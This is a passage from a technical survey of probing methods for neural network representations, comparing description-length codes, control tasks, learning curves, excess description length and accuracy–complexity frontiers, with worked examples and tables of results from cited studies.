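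| Labels in the block | Labels the probe has trained on | A, bits per label | A, bits | B, bits per label | B, bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 2 | 200 | 2 | 200 |
| 100 | 100 | 1.0 | 100 | 1.6 | 160 |
| 200 | 200 | 0.6 | 120 | 1.2 | 240 |
| 600 | 400 | 0.4 | 240 | 0.4 | 240 |
| Total | | | 660 | | 840 |

Both probes finish at 0.4 bits per label, so final loss alone does not distinguish the two representations. The codelength for representation B is 180 bits longer because its probe learned the task later. The uniform code would take 2,000 bits, so A compresses the labels by a factor of 3.0 and B by 2.4.

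The online code has no separate term for complexity. As *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) points out, it depends on the learning algorithm but includes no penalty for model size. Voita and Titov calculate the probe's complexity by subtracting the cross-entropy of a probe trained on all the data from the code length. If that probe also needs 0.4 bits per label, the labels take 400 bits, which leaves 260 bits for the probe on A and 440 for the probe on B. The first block accounts for 160 of these bits in both cases, because the first 100 labels take 2 bits each, rather than 0.4, whatever the representation.

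Interpreting this difference as the number of bits needed to describe the probe requires justification, since every bit Alice sends encodes a label and none encodes a weight. Blier and Ollivier argued informally that the message must contain the model, because Bob can rebuild it at the end. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this claim. The expected difference is at least as large as the description length of the trained weights, under the distribution of weights that the training algorithm produces. The proof covers networks that fit their training labels almost perfectly. A linear probe on a large dataset usually can't do that, so the interpretation remains informal for such probes.

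### Control tasks under both codes

Voita and Titov tested both codes on the part-of-speech control task, in which each word type has a random tag. They used ELMo, the same newspaper text as Hewitt and Liang, and the large MLP with two hidden layers that had shown low selectivity. Layer 0 is ELMo's input layer, which gives a word the same vector in every sentence. Each cell gives the real task first and the control task second, with codelengths in thousands of bits (kbits):

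| ELMo layer | Accuracy, % | Variational code | Online code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7 / 96.3 | 163 / 267 | 173 / 302 |
| 1 | 97.5 / 91.9 | 85 / 470 | 96 / 515 |
| 2 | 97.3 / 89.4 | 103 / 612 | 115 / 717 |

At layer 0, the probe is more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones. This is expected, because a random tag depends only on the word, which the layer 0 vector identifies, while a real tag sometimes depends on the sentence. But the random tags take far more bits to send under either code.

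The pruned probes explain where many of those bits went. All of them started with 1,024 inputs and two hidden layers of 1,000 units. The table gives the inputs and hidden units that survived, with the number of weights that these sizes imply for 45 tags:

| ELMo layer | Real task | Weights | Control task | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 406-33-49 | 17,220 | 427-214-137 | 126,861 |
| 1 | 664-55-35 | 40,020 | 824-272-260 | 306,548 |
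| 2 | 750-75-41 | 61,170 | 815-308-481 | 420,813 |

At layer 0, the control task needed a probe with seven times as many weights as the linguistic task did. Hewitt and Liang had searched by hand for probes small enough to be selective, whereas here the training procedure determined the size automatically.

On the real task, layer 0 has the smallest probe, but layer 1 has the shortest code. Layer 0 lacks information about context, so its small probe makes more errors, and these add more to the code than the smaller probe saves. Description length therefore measures accuracy and complexity together. To measure complexity alone, a researcher has to look at the probe's share of the code.

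Voita and Titov repeated the experiment with ten probe settings: one or two hidden layers, each with 1,000, 500, 250, 100 or 50 units. At layer 0, accuracy was higher on the control task in eight of the ten settings, and codelength was longer on the control task in all ten. At the other two layers, accuracy was higher on the real task in every setting, as expected. On the real task, the variational codelengths barely changed with the setting, staying between 82 and 85 kbits at layer 1. On the control task, they ranged from 611 to 875 kbits at layer 2, where the narrowest probes had the longest codes.

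These results show that the codes work as intended, but the control task is an easy test for them. Alice has to tell Bob the random tag of every word type, and his vectors can't help him predict it. If the text had 40,000 word types and a random tag took 4 bits to specify, any code would need about 160 kbits on average, however good the probe. Real tags follow patterns that many words share, so they can take far fewer bits. Codelength was therefore almost certain to separate the two tasks, and this is little evidence that it ranks two good representations correctly.

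A better test is the comparison between layers 1 and 2 on the real task, where nobody knows the right answer. Accuracy was higher for layer 1 with one random seed (97.48% against 97.31%) and higher for layer 2 with another (97.48% against 97.38%). Layer 1 had the shorter codelength by a clear margin with all five seeds. This stability doesn't prove that the ranking is right, but an experimenter can expect to get the same ranking with a different seed.

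### Trained and untrained networks

Voita and Titov also compared ELMo with a copy in which random matrices replaced all the weights above layer 0. They used seven tasks in which the probe receives the vectors for one or two stretches of text and predicts a label. For example, it might have to say which kind of entity a name refers to. Five of the tasks are below, with the layer 1 results for the trained network first and the untrained one second:

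| Task | Accuracy, % | Online code, kbits | Online code for layer 0, kbits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 97.8 / 95.7 | 192 / 294 | 462 |
| Constituent labels | 86.4 / 77.6 | 570 / 1,081 | 1,149 |
| Dependency labels | 94.0 / 90.3 | 74 / 106 | 175 |
| Named entities | 95.0 / 93.5 | 27 / 35 | 40 |
| Coreference | 92.9 / 90.7 | 51 / 65 | 60 |

On parts of speech, the accuracies differ by only 2.1 points, while the untrained network's code is 53% longer. Voita and Titov take such gaps as evidence that codelength is more informative than accuracy. However, part of the contrast arises because both accuracies are close to 100%, which makes the difference between them look small. The untrained network's error rate is 4.3%, almost twice the trained network's 2.2%.

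They also conclude that even an untrained network's contextual vectors are better than layer 0. This is true for most of the tasks, but on coreference (deciding whether two phrases refer to the same thing) the untrained network's online code is longer, at 65 kbits against 60 for layer 0. For parts of speech, an untrained network gives most of the benefit of context, shortening the code by 168 kbits compared with layer 0. Training shortens it by another 102 kbits.

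The variational and online codes gave similar results in these comparisons, except for a few of the smaller differences. The agreement surprised Voita and Titov, because Blier and Ollivier had found that variational codes compressed image labels poorly. They recommend the online code for convenience, since it only requires training an ordinary probe on growing portions of the data, and the variational code for researchers who want to inspect the pruned probe.

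### The choice of prior

In *Pareto Probing*, Pimentel and colleagues object that the length of such a code depends on the prior, and that a researcher can always "hack" the prior to favour one probe over another. The formula for the variational code shows how. Suppose that one probe has five weights with mean 1 and another has a single weight with mean 5, that each of these weights has a standard deviation of 0.1, and that all other weights keep the prior's distribution and cost nothing. The prices of the two probes, in bits, are:

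| Probe | Prior with standard deviation 1 | Prior with standard deviation 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Five weights of 1 | 16.6 | 29.6 |
| One weight of 5 | 20.6 | 6.1 |

The first probe is simpler under the narrow prior, but the second is simpler under the wide prior. Rescaling the representation has a similar effect, because it changes the size of the weights and so the number of bits needed to encode them under a fixed prior.

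Pimentel and colleagues also connect their own complexity measure, the nuclear norm, to description length. They define a prior over the matrix of a linear probe as

$$p(W) \propto \exp\left(-\tfrac{\lambda}{2} \lVert W \rVert_*^2\right)$$

and state that it is equivalent to a matrix normal distribution, which here would make every entry of $W$ an independent Gaussian. This is a mistake. The exponent of that Gaussian contains $\mathrm{tr}(W^\top W)$, which is the sum of the squared entries of $W$. That sum is the squared Frobenius norm, not the squared nuclear norm. If $W$ has singular values 3 and 4, then $\mathrm{tr}(W^\top W) = 9 + 16 = 25$, while the squared nuclear norm is $(3 + 4)^2 = 49$. The two are equal only if $W$ has at most one non-zero singular value.

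A Gaussian prior therefore corresponds to ordinary weight decay. The penalty that Pimentel and colleagues used in training, $\lambda \lVert W \rVert_*$, corresponds to a prior proportional to $\exp(-\lambda \lVert W \rVert_*)$, in which the norm is not squared. The error does not weaken their objection or affect their experiments, which used the nuclear norm directly. But their nuclear norm results are not description lengths under a Gaussian prior.

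One code avoids priors altogether. Li, Bornschein and Hutter (2023), in *Evaluating Representations with Readout Model Switching*, list it among the standard ways of computing a description length, under the name normalised maximum likelihood. For a probe family with discrete labels, it is

$$-\log_2 p(y \mid \hat\theta(y)) + \log_2 \sum_{y'} p(y' \mid \hat\theta(y'))$$

where $\hat\theta(y)$ are the weights that fit the labels $y$ best and the sum is over every possible labelling $y'$. The second term is large if the family can fit many labellings well. For ten yes/no labels and a family that can fit all 1,024 labellings perfectly, the first term is 0 and the second is 10 bits, so the code is no shorter than sending the labels directly. This is close to the idea behind testing a probe on shuffled labels. Computing the sum is usually impractical, though, because it requires the best fit to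 every labelling.

The online code needs no prior over weights either, but its codelength depends on choices that act much like a prior, including the starting weights, the learning rate, the order of the examples and the positions of the blocks. In the example with A and B, suppose Alice merges the second and third blocks and encodes all 300 labels with the probe trained on the first 100. If the average number of bits per label stays the same as in the second block, the totals rise from 660 and 840 bits to 740 and 920. Codelengths are therefore comparable only if the researcher uses the same blocks for both representations.

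### Letting the data choose the prior

Immer, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2021), in *Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias*, respond to the problem by comparing many priors and keeping the best one for each representation. They score a prior by its Bayesian evidence, the probability that it gives to the observed labels before the probe has trained on any of them:

$$p(y \mid x, P) = \int p(y \mid x, \theta)\, p(\theta \mid P)\, d\theta$$

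Here $P$ is a probe specification, consisting of an architecture and a prior over its weights. The quantity $-\log_2 p(y \mid x, P)$ is a codelength, and the variational code with the same prior is never shorter. Choosing the specification with the highest evidence $p(y \mid x, P)$ is therefore the same as choosing the one with the shortest code.

The evidence penalises complexity because the probabilities of all possible labellings must add up to one. With ten yes/no labels, a specification that makes all 1,024 labellings equally likely takes 10 bits to encode any of them. A simpler specification might split half of its probability evenly among four labellings and the other half evenly among the rest. The real labels then take 3 bits to encode if they are one of those four, and about 11 if not.

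Immer and colleagues considered linear probes and MLPs with one or two hidden layers of 100 units, and adjusted the strength of weight decay automatically. They covered 28 tasks, including part of speech, tense, number and case in six languages. Their results depended on the task:

- A multilingual BERT had higher evidence than fastText on dependency labels in every language, and on case in every language except Turkish.
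- fastText had higher evidence on tense, and on all the word-level tasks in Turkish. Immer and colleagues suggest that this is because fastText builds its vectors from pieces of words, and Turkish words consist of many such pieces.
- On the word-level and dependency tasks, the best probe for the pre-trained vectors usually had a hidden layer.
- On two of the four sentence-level tasks, the best probe was linear for every representation, and the evidence was not much higher than for random vectors.

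Immer and colleagues report that random vectors never beat pre-trained ones. They drew a new random vector for each token, so the vectors did not identify the word. The random vectors that did well in earlier probing studies were fixed for each word type, and are much harder to beat. Immer and colleagues also tested a representation of this kind, which they call "word identity", and it did better than the fully random one.

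Their experiments also show that a linear probe can be too complex. On German part-of-speech labelling with BERT, weak weight decay produced a growing gap between the probe's training and test losses, and the evidence fell. When they gave each weight its own regularisation strength, regularisation pushed a large group of weights in the best linear probes for English to practically zero.

This method replaces one prior with the best of a set, but the researcher still has to choose the set. A strict code would also count the bits Alice needs to tell Bob which prior she picked. Identifying one of 1,000 specifications takes only 10 bits, which is negligible when there are thousands of labels to send. But if each weight has a separate strength, she would have to send one setting per weight, and the evidence does not include those bits.

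### Switching between probes

Li, Bornschein and Hutter let several probes make predictions side by side, and their code can move from one probe to another as the data grow. They call a probe a readout model. The best probe often changes with the number of labels, since a linear probe may predict better after 100 examples and an MLP after 10,000. If $\xi_t$ is the probe in use at example $t$, and $\hat\theta_k$ are the weights that probe $k$ has learned from the earlier examples, the codelength is

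$$L_{\mathrm{switch}} = -\log_2 \sum_{\xi_{1:n}} \prod_{t=1}^{n} p\big(y_t \mid x_t, \hat\theta_{\xi_t}\big)\, p(\xi_t \mid \xi_{t-1})$$

The sum covers every possible sequence of probes, and $p(\xi_t \mid \xi_{t-1})$ is the agreed probability of moving from one probe to another. A standard algorithm computes the sum without listing the sequences.

In practice, Alice and Bob average the probes' predictions and give more weight to the probes that have predicted well so far. Suppose they start with equal weights, and a linear probe gives the first correct label a probability of 0.8 while an MLP gives it 0.2. The average is 0.5, so the label takes 1 bit to encode. The weights then become 0.8 and 0.2. If the probes give the next correct label the same probabilities as before and no switching is allowed, the average is 0.68 and the label takes 0.56 bits.

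This code still has a prior, but only over the choice of probe. With eight equally likely probes and no switching, Alice sends at most 3 bits more than if she had known the best probe from the start. Li, Bornschein and Hutter prove that, for simple statistical models, allowing switches adds an overhead that grows with the logarithm of the number of examples. They acknowledge that neural networks do not meet the theorem's assumptions. In their experiments, codes that allowed switching were clearly shorter than codes that did not.

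They used this method to compare image-recognition networks on 19 classification tasks, with probes ranging from linear classifiers to MLPs with seven hidden layers. The table gives each network's average rank over the tasks, where lower is better. The MLP column uses the best accuracy any MLP reached.

| Network and training method | Linear probe, accuracy | Best MLP, accuracy | Switching code |
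|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, DINO | 2.26 | 1.84 | 1.89 |
| ResNet-50, BYOL | 2.37 | 2.63 | 2.53 |
| ViT-B/16, MAE | 3.84 | 3.24 | 3.79 |
| ViT-B/16, supervised | 4.18 | 4.21 | 4.16 |
| ResNet-50, SimCLR | 4.53 | 4.63 | 4.21 |
| ResNet-50, supervised | 3.82 | 4.45 | 4.42 |

The supervised ResNet-50 ranks third with a linear probe, fifth with MLPs and last with the switching code. Li, Bornschein and Hutter cite such changes as a reason to prefer a single measure that covers all the probes. However, their significance test requires two average ranks to differ by at least 1.894, and the last four networks are closer together than that in every column. The table does not settle the order of these four under any of the three methods, so it is weak evidence that the methods disagree.

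Li, Bornschein and Hutter also found that tasks about structure, such as counting objects or estimating distances, tended to favour deeper MLPs. Using one linear probe for all 19 tasks would have missed this. They note as an open problem that reordering the examples changes the codelength, though the effect appeared small in practice.

### Recent uses

Researchers now use online codes outside language. Pagani, Cominelli and colleagues (2026), in *Preliminary Insights in Chronos Frequency Data Understanding and Reconstruction*, studied Chronos-Bolt, an Amazon model that forecasts time series. They gave it pure sine waves of between 2 and 250 cycles per second and trained linear probes to tell whether the frequency was above or below a threshold, using seven different frequency ranges. They report the space saving, which is the share of the uniform code that the probe makes unnecessary:

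$$1 - \frac{L^{\mathrm{online}}}{L^{\mathrm{uniform}}}$$

In the earlier example with A and B, the space savings are 0.67 and 0.58. In Chronos-Bolt, space savings were close to 1 after each of the four decoder blocks but lower at the output layer, especially for low frequencies. Accuracy was also almost perfect after the four blocks, and at the output layer it rose from 86% for the lowest frequency range to 99.5% for the highest. For this task, codelength led to the same conclusions as accuracy would have.

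Pagani and colleagues also trained the probes on random labels and found space savings of zero or less, which they take as confirmation that the probes were selective. Their description suggests that they assigned each example its own random label. If so, the test can reveal leaks between blocks but not how much the probe could memorise, which is also a limit of scoring shuffled labels on held-out data.

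*Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (Sun, Atanasova and colleagues, 2025) applies the online code to explanations instead of internal vectors. A highlight explanation scores each word of a prompt by how much it influenced the model's answer. Sun and colleagues trained a probe to predict from the highest scores whether the model had answered from the supplied text or from memory, and reported the average number of bits per label. They also estimated the mutual information between the scores and the model's choice, but warned that this estimate is prone to overfitting because it has no complexity penalty. The two measures showed similar trends in their experiments.

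## How does the amount of training data change the result?

The online code retrains a probe on a growing share of the labels, so the code's length depends partly on how quickly the probe learns. Some researchers give a probe fewer labels to limit what it gains from memorising, while others count how many labels it needs to reach a chosen loss.

### Training a probe on fewer labels

Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, compared recurrent networks trained on tasks such as language modelling and translation with a network whose weights were still random. Their probe was an MLP with 1,000 hidden units. It predicted either parts of speech or supertags, which are detailed grammatical categories that specify how a word combines with its neighbours (the data contain 1,327 of them). They trained the probe on all the labelled sentences, on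 10% of them, and on 1%, which is about 400 sentences. The accuracies on the first layer, in per cent, were:

| Task | Representation | All sentences | 10% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | Language model | 96.7 | 96.0 | 94.8 |
| Part of speech | Untrained network | 93.7 | 90.5 | 74.5 |
| Part of speech | No network, each word's most common tag | 89.9 | 88.6 | 81.8 |
| Supertags | Language model | 93.0 | 90.1 | 83.9 |
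| Supertags | Untrained network | 85.4 | 77.0 | 60.9 |
| Supertags | No network, each word's most common tag | 71.6 | 68.3 | 62.3 |

With all the training sentences, the language model led the untrained network by 3 points on part-of-speech tagging. With 1% of them, it led by 20 points, and the untrained network did worse than a lookup table.

Zhang and Bowman's explanation is that an untrained network's vector still identifies the neighbouring words. Given enough labels, the probe can memorise which tags go with which combinations of words, but with few labels, most combinations in the test data did not appear in its training data. To test this, they trained probes to predict which of about 1,000 words appeared a fixed distance away. Probes on the untrained network were more accurate than those on any trained network. This shows that the probe could have memorised word combinations, but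 not that it did so when predicting tags.

Some rankings also reversed with less training data. With all the sentences, a network trained to reproduce its own input scored 91.8% on parts of speech, below the untrained network. With 1% of the sentences, it scored 80.1%, well above the untrained network. Within the untrained network, the first layer scored higher than the input layer with all the sentences (93.7% against 90.2%) but lower with 1% (74.5% against 79.1%).

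Training a probe on less data leaves the probe family unchanged, unlike reducing its rank or width, but the labels the probe memorises help less on new text. This is probably why Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech probes became more selective when trained on fewer sentences.

### The loss–data curve

Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, plot a probe's loss on held-out data against the number of labels it trained on. Let $L(n)$ be the loss after $n$ labels, averaged over random choices of the training set. Several familiar measures can be read from this curve:

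- The held-out loss in an ordinary probing experiment is the height of the curve at the size of the dataset.
- The online codelength is the area under the curve up to that size, if Alice retrains the probe after every label.
- The mutual information depends on the height that the curve approaches as $n$ grows without limit, provided the probe family contains the true distribution.

If the curves for two representations cross, the dataset's size can decide which representation looks better. Suppose that there are four classes and that representations P and Q need the following numbers of bits per label:

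| Labels the probe has trained on | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 100 | 2 | 2 |
| 100 to 999 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 or more | 0.5 | 0.2 |

For a dataset of $n \ge 1{,}000$ labels, the codelengths are

$$P:\; 200 + 0.5\,(n - 100) = 0.5n + 150$$

$$Q:\; 200 + 900 + 0.2\,(n - 1{,}000) = 0.2n + 900$$

The online codes for P and Q are both 1,400 bits long at $n = 2{,}500$ labels. P's code is shorter below that size, and Q's is shorter above it. The held-out loss is lower for P below 1,000 labels and lower for Q above that. With 2,000 labels, Q has the lower loss (0.2 against 0.5 bits), but P has the shorter code (1,150 against 1,300 bits).

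Whitney and colleagues found such reversals in practice. They repeated the part-of-speech experiment on ELMo with the same two-layer MLP as Voita and Titov, measuring in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits):

| ELMo layer | Loss, 461 labels | Loss, 474,838 labels | Codelength, 461 labels | Codelength, 474,838 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | 0.17 | 885 | 92,403 |
| 1 | 0.74 | 0.08 | 1,009 | 52,649 |
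| 2 | 0.87 | 0.09 | 1,018 | 65,469 |

Layer 0 has the shortest code with 461 labels and the longest with 474,838. Whitney and colleagues write that the best representation by either loss or codelength changes with the amount of training data, but here only the best by codelength changes. Layer 1 has the lowest loss at both sizes, although its lead over layer 0 at 461 labels is tiny.

On images of handwritten digits, the representation that both measures ranked first changed with the number of labels. With 60 labels, it was an eight-number summary from a network trained to generate digits. With 31,936, it was the last hidden layer of a network trained on photographs of objects.

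In a theoretical example, also from Whitney and colleagues, each input is a string of $d$ bits, and the label is 1 if a fixed, unknown subset of the bits contains an odd number of ones. One representation is the label, flipped 10% of the time. A probe can copy it and get 90% right from the start, but can never do better. The other representation is the raw string, which is useless until the training set contains $d$ linearly independent strings. The probe can then find the subset by Gaussian elimination, and its accuracy jumps to 100%. For $d = 20$, a random sample of 30 strings is enough about 999 times in 1,000.

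This reversal depends on the learning method. If the subset has at least two bits, a linear probe cannot compute the label from the raw string, for the same reason it could not tell whether exactly one of $a$ and $b$ was 1. The noisy label is therefore better for a linear probe at every dataset size.

### How many labels a probe needs to reach a target

To avoid this dependence on dataset size, Whitney and colleagues fix a target loss $\varepsilon$ and measure how hard it is to reach. The $\varepsilon$ sample complexity is the smallest number of training labels that reaches the target:

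$$\min\{\,n : L(n) \le \varepsilon\,\}$$

The surplus description length is the area between the curve and a horizontal line at $\varepsilon$:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{\infty} \max\big(0,\; L(i) - \varepsilon\big)$$

Q needs 1,000 labels to reach a target of 0.3 bits, and its surplus description length is 100 × 1.7 + 900 × 0.7 = 800 bits. P never reaches the target, so its surplus grows by 0.2 bits with every label, without limit.

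The sum has infinitely many terms, but if more data never makes the probe worse, every term is zero once the loss curve drops below $\varepsilon$, so a finite dataset is enough. If the labels run out before then, the researcher can report only a lower bound. For ELMo, Whitney and colleagues set $\varepsilon$ to 0.1 nats. With 461 labels, no layer reached this target, so they could report only that each needed more than 461. With the full dataset, layer 1 needed 237,967 labels, layer 2 needed all 474,838, and layer 0 did not reach the target. These counts are approximate because they trained probes on only a limited number of dataset sizes.

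The lower bounds on surplus description length should not be used to rank representations. At 461 labels, they were 479, 529 and 562 nats for layers 0, 1 and 2, which would put layer 0 first.

The ranking now depends on the target instead of the dataset. With a target of 0.6 bits, P needs only 100 labels and Q still needs 1,000, so P ranks higher. Whitney and colleagues suggest that research benchmarks fix $\varepsilon$ in advance, for example at the validation loss of a large model trained on the raw inputs. An engineer who knows what performance a product needs can use that as the target. A researcher studying how a network stores grammar has no such natural target, so plotting the whole curve is more informative than picking one value.

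Both measures also depend on the probe and how it is trained. Whitney and colleagues suggest combining several learning algorithms, and Li, Bornschein and Hutter later did this with their switching code.

### Excess description length

In *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, Donoway, Joren and colleagues remove the need to choose a target or know the best achievable loss. They use the loss that the trained model actually reaches on test data:

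$$\mathrm{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell_i - n\,L_{\mathrm{test}}$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the loss on label $i$ before the model has trained on it, so the sum is the online codelength. $L_{\mathrm{test}}$ is the final model's average loss on held-out examples. A researcher can compute both from an ordinary training run and a test set.

Voita and Titov did a similar subtraction, using the final probe's loss on the labels being sent. If the probe has memorised those labels, that loss is near zero, so almost the whole code length counts as the probe's complexity.

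With 2,500 labels, the codes for P and Q are both 1,400 bits long, but their excess description lengths differ greatly:

$$P:\; 1{,}400 - 2{,}500 \times 0.5 = 150 \qquad Q:\; 1{,}400 - 2{,}500 \times 0.2 = 900$$

Q's probe learned more from the labels, while most of the length of P's code comes from errors that its probe never learned to avoid. A small excess therefore indicates a good representation only if the test loss is also low, so the two have to be reported together. The excess can also change with the number of labels. With 500 labels, Q's code is 600 bits long and its probe's test loss is still 1.0 bit per label, so the excess is only 100 bits.

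The expected excess cannot be negative if no training step raises the expected loss on new data. Training for too long can break this condition. For example, if a probe averages 0.5 bits per label on its first pass through 1,000 labels and then overfits until its test loss is 0.6 bits per label, the excess is 500 − 600 = −100 bits. Small negative values can also arise by chance because the test set is finite.

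If every example has its own random label, the excess should be close to zero. With four equally likely classes, for example, training and test labels each take about 2 bits. Donoway and colleagues state that this holds even if the model memorises its training labels, because memorising does not reduce the test loss. But memorising can raise the test loss. A confident probe that gives one class a probability of 0.97 and the other three 0.01 each would need about 5 bits per random test label, so the excess would probably be negative.

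Hewitt and Liang's control task would instead give a large positive excess, even though the probe has only memorised, because the task assigns the same random tag to every token of a word, including new ones.

Donoway and colleagues designed the measure for fine-tuning, which continues training the whole language model. They want to tell whether fine-tuning brings out an ability the model already had, which should take few bits, or teaches a new one. This interpretation does not transfer directly to a probe, which usually starts from random weights and so has no earlier ability to bring out. The formula still applies, and a low excess together with a low test loss is good evidence that a property is easy to read from the vectors. The condition for a non-negative excess is easier to meet with a linear probe, because gradient descent on a convex loss satisfies it at a suitable learning rate.

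One of their simplified models also applies to probes. If a task consists of $k$ separate, equally common concepts, a random sample needs about $k \ln k$ examples, or somewhat more, to contain all of them. For 45 equally common tags, this takes 198 words on average. Real tags vary widely in frequency, so a probe needs many more words of training data to cover the rare ones.

### Choosing the size of a probing dataset

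An experimenter also needs enough data to be confident that one probe or representation really is better than another. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On the data requirements of probing*, recommend starting with a small pilot study and measuring the gap between the two accuracies. They then use a generalisation bound to find how many training labels would keep each accuracy within half that gap of the best its probe family can reach, so that the order is unlikely to change:

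$$n = \frac{2 \ln(2|\mathcal{F}|/\delta)}{(\text{gap}/2)^2}$$

$|\mathcal{F}|$ is the number of different probes in the family, and $\delta$, which they set to $10^{-8}$, is the probability that the bound fails. For a probe with $D + 1$ weights of 32 bits each, they take $|\mathcal{F}|$ to be $2^{32} \times (D+1)$. This is a mistake, because each weight can take $2^{32}$ values independently, so the number of probes is $2^{32(D+1)}$. For BERT, where $D = 768$, and a gap of 3.44 points, they recommend about 325,000 training labels. The correct count gives about 115 million.

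Their experiments are a better guide than the bound. They drew many samples from the test set and counted how often McNemar's test found a significant difference between two probes. The test uses only the examples that exactly one of the probes gets right. If two probes disagree on 300 of 10,000 examples and one of them is right on 170 of those, the statistic is (170 − 130)²/300 = 5.3, above the usual threshold of 3.84. With the same proportions in 1,000 examples, the statistic is 0.53.

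Zhu and colleagues wanted enough data to detect a real difference at least 80% of the time. For predicting tense, they needed 4,096 test sentences and 16,384 training sentences to distinguish BERT from GloVe, which gives each word type one fixed vector. That is about a twentieth of what their formula recommended. On a task about swapped words, even 16,384 test sentences were not enough to distinguish a linear probe on BERT from an MLP with 20 hidden units. They conclude that the comparison has "collapsed" and that more data would not help, though a very small difference could exist.

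### Learning curves on large language models

Studies of large language models often use much less data. *How Do LLMs Persuade?* (2025) cites earlier probing studies to support its claim that a few hundred examples are enough. The vectors in these models usually contain several thousand numbers, so a linear probe can typically fit any labelling of a few hundred examples. Label-shuffled complexity would then be 100% for every representation and could not distinguish between them, though learning curves on held-out data still can.

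Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, trained linear probes on Gemma-3-27B-IT to detect three properties of conversations: whether the situation is high-stakes, whether the assistant's reply could harm someone, and whether the reply follows the user's instruction. Other language models wrote the training conversations, and the training sets ranged from 10 to 590 of them. Checkervarty fitted each curve of AUROC scores with

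$$A(n) = L + \frac{U - L}{1 + (n/m)^{-k}}$$

where $L$ is the starting level, $U$ is the plateau and $k$ is the steepness. At $n = m$, the probe has made half of its total gain. The median value of this half-gain size was 22 conversations for the high-stakes and harm probes and 164 for the instruction probes.

The instruction probes needed more data mainly because their task covers situations that have little in common, such as refusing without reason and contradicting a supplied document. When Checkervarty trained and tested on one kind of situation at a time, the half-gain size was between 7 and 11 conversations for all three properties. But probes trained on one kind and tested on the others had an AUROC of 0.98 for high-stakes situations and only 0.80 for instructions. As with the 45 tags, the number of labels needed depended largely on how many different cases the training data had to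 cover.

The half-gain size is relative to each curve's plateau, so it can be small even for a representation that never supports a good probe. For example, P would have a small half-gain size despite never reaching a loss of 0.3 bits. The conversation counts also understate the labelling effort because they exclude the separate sets of 290 to 1,908 labelled conversations that Checkervarty used to decide when to stop training.

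The number of examples a probe needs also depends on how they are divided between the classes. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, trained probes to detect spam with 1 to 10 spam emails. Adding 1,750 ordinary emails, rather than only as many as there were spam emails, raised the AUROC of the five best probes by 0.045 on average. With 50 to 150 spam emails, the extra ordinary ones made no difference. The probes also tended to need fewer spam emails on larger Qwen3 models, though not in every case.

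Crossing curves appear in large models too. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) gives these AUROC scores for probes trained on up to 900 examples to predict when a model should use an external tool:

| Model | 90 examples | 225 examples | 900 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.894 | 0.926 | 0.948 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.882 | 0.929 | 0.957 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.823 | 0.885 | 0.927 |
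| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.826 | 0.908 | 0.936 |

The Qwen3-4B probe scores highest with 90 training examples, and the Qwen3-14B probe scores highest with 900. The gaps are about 0.01, so the reversal may be noise, and testing this would require repeated runs with different training samples. The Llama-3.3-70B probe gained 0.11 between 90 and 900 examples, twice the Qwen3-4B probe's gain, so comparing the models only at 90 examples would have made the 70B model's representations look much worse than they do with more data.

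## How is an accuracy–complexity frontier built, and what has it shown?

An accuracy–complexity frontier varies the complexity of the probe while keeping the data fixed, whereas a learning curve varies the amount of data for a fixed probe family. Pimentel and colleagues proposed the frontier in *Pareto Probing* as a way to compare representations without choosing one probe in advance. Other researchers have since drawn similar curves to compare kinds of probe, some with the computation needed to run the probe on the horizontal axis instead of complexity.

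### From trained probes to a frontier

One probe dominates another if it is at least as accurate and at least as simple, and strictly better on at least one of the two. The Pareto frontier consists of the probes that no other probe dominates. For example, a probe with complexity 0.3 and accuracy 80% dominates one with complexity 0.4 and accuracy 75%, but not one with complexity 1.0 and accuracy 90%, because the latter is more accurate.

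For part-of-speech and dependency arc labelling, the procedure in *Pareto Probing* was:

1. Choose a language, a task and a representation. The languages were Basque, English, Finnish, Marathi and Turkish. The representations were a multilingual BERT, fastText, one-hot and random vectors, plus ALBERT and RoBERTa for English.
2. Train 50 linear probes with a nuclear norm penalty, varying its strength $\lambda$ between $2^{-10}$ and 8 and including some probes with no penalty.
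3. Train another 50 linear probes with a limit on their rank.
4. Train 50 MLPs with random settings: zero to five hidden layers, 32 to 1,024 units per layer, and dropout between 0 and 0.5. Train each architecture again on shuffled labels to measure how much it can memorise.
5. Plot every probe as a point, with its complexity on the horizontal axis and its accuracy on the vertical axis. Each complexity measure has its own plot.
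6. Remove the dominated points and compute the area under the rest.

A penalised probe's position on the horizontal axis is the nuclear norm of its trained matrix, not the value of $\lambda$, so the researcher does not know in advance where the points will fall. The method also takes a lot of compute. Each combination of language, task and representation requires 100 runs for the linear probes and up to 150 for the MLPs, because each MLP is trained on the real labels, on shuffled labels and, for contextual representations, on shuffled words.

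Pimentel and colleagues call a probe Pareto optimal if no other probe is both more accurate and simpler. This differs slightly from the usual definition when probes tie. If two rank-5 probes score 80% and 85%, both could count as optimal under this definition because neither is simpler, while the usual definition keeps only the more accurate one. The area under the frontier is the same either way.

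A frontier also tends to select probes that scored well by chance. Suppose 50 probes all have a true accuracy of 90%, and a researcher measures each on 10,000 words. Each measurement has a standard error of 0.3 points, so the best of 50 independent measurements would be about 90.7%. Probes tested on the same words tend to make the same mistakes, which reduces this effect. Even so, very small gaps between frontiers are weak evidence of a real difference, especially as the tables in *Pareto Probing* have no error bars.

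### The area under a frontier

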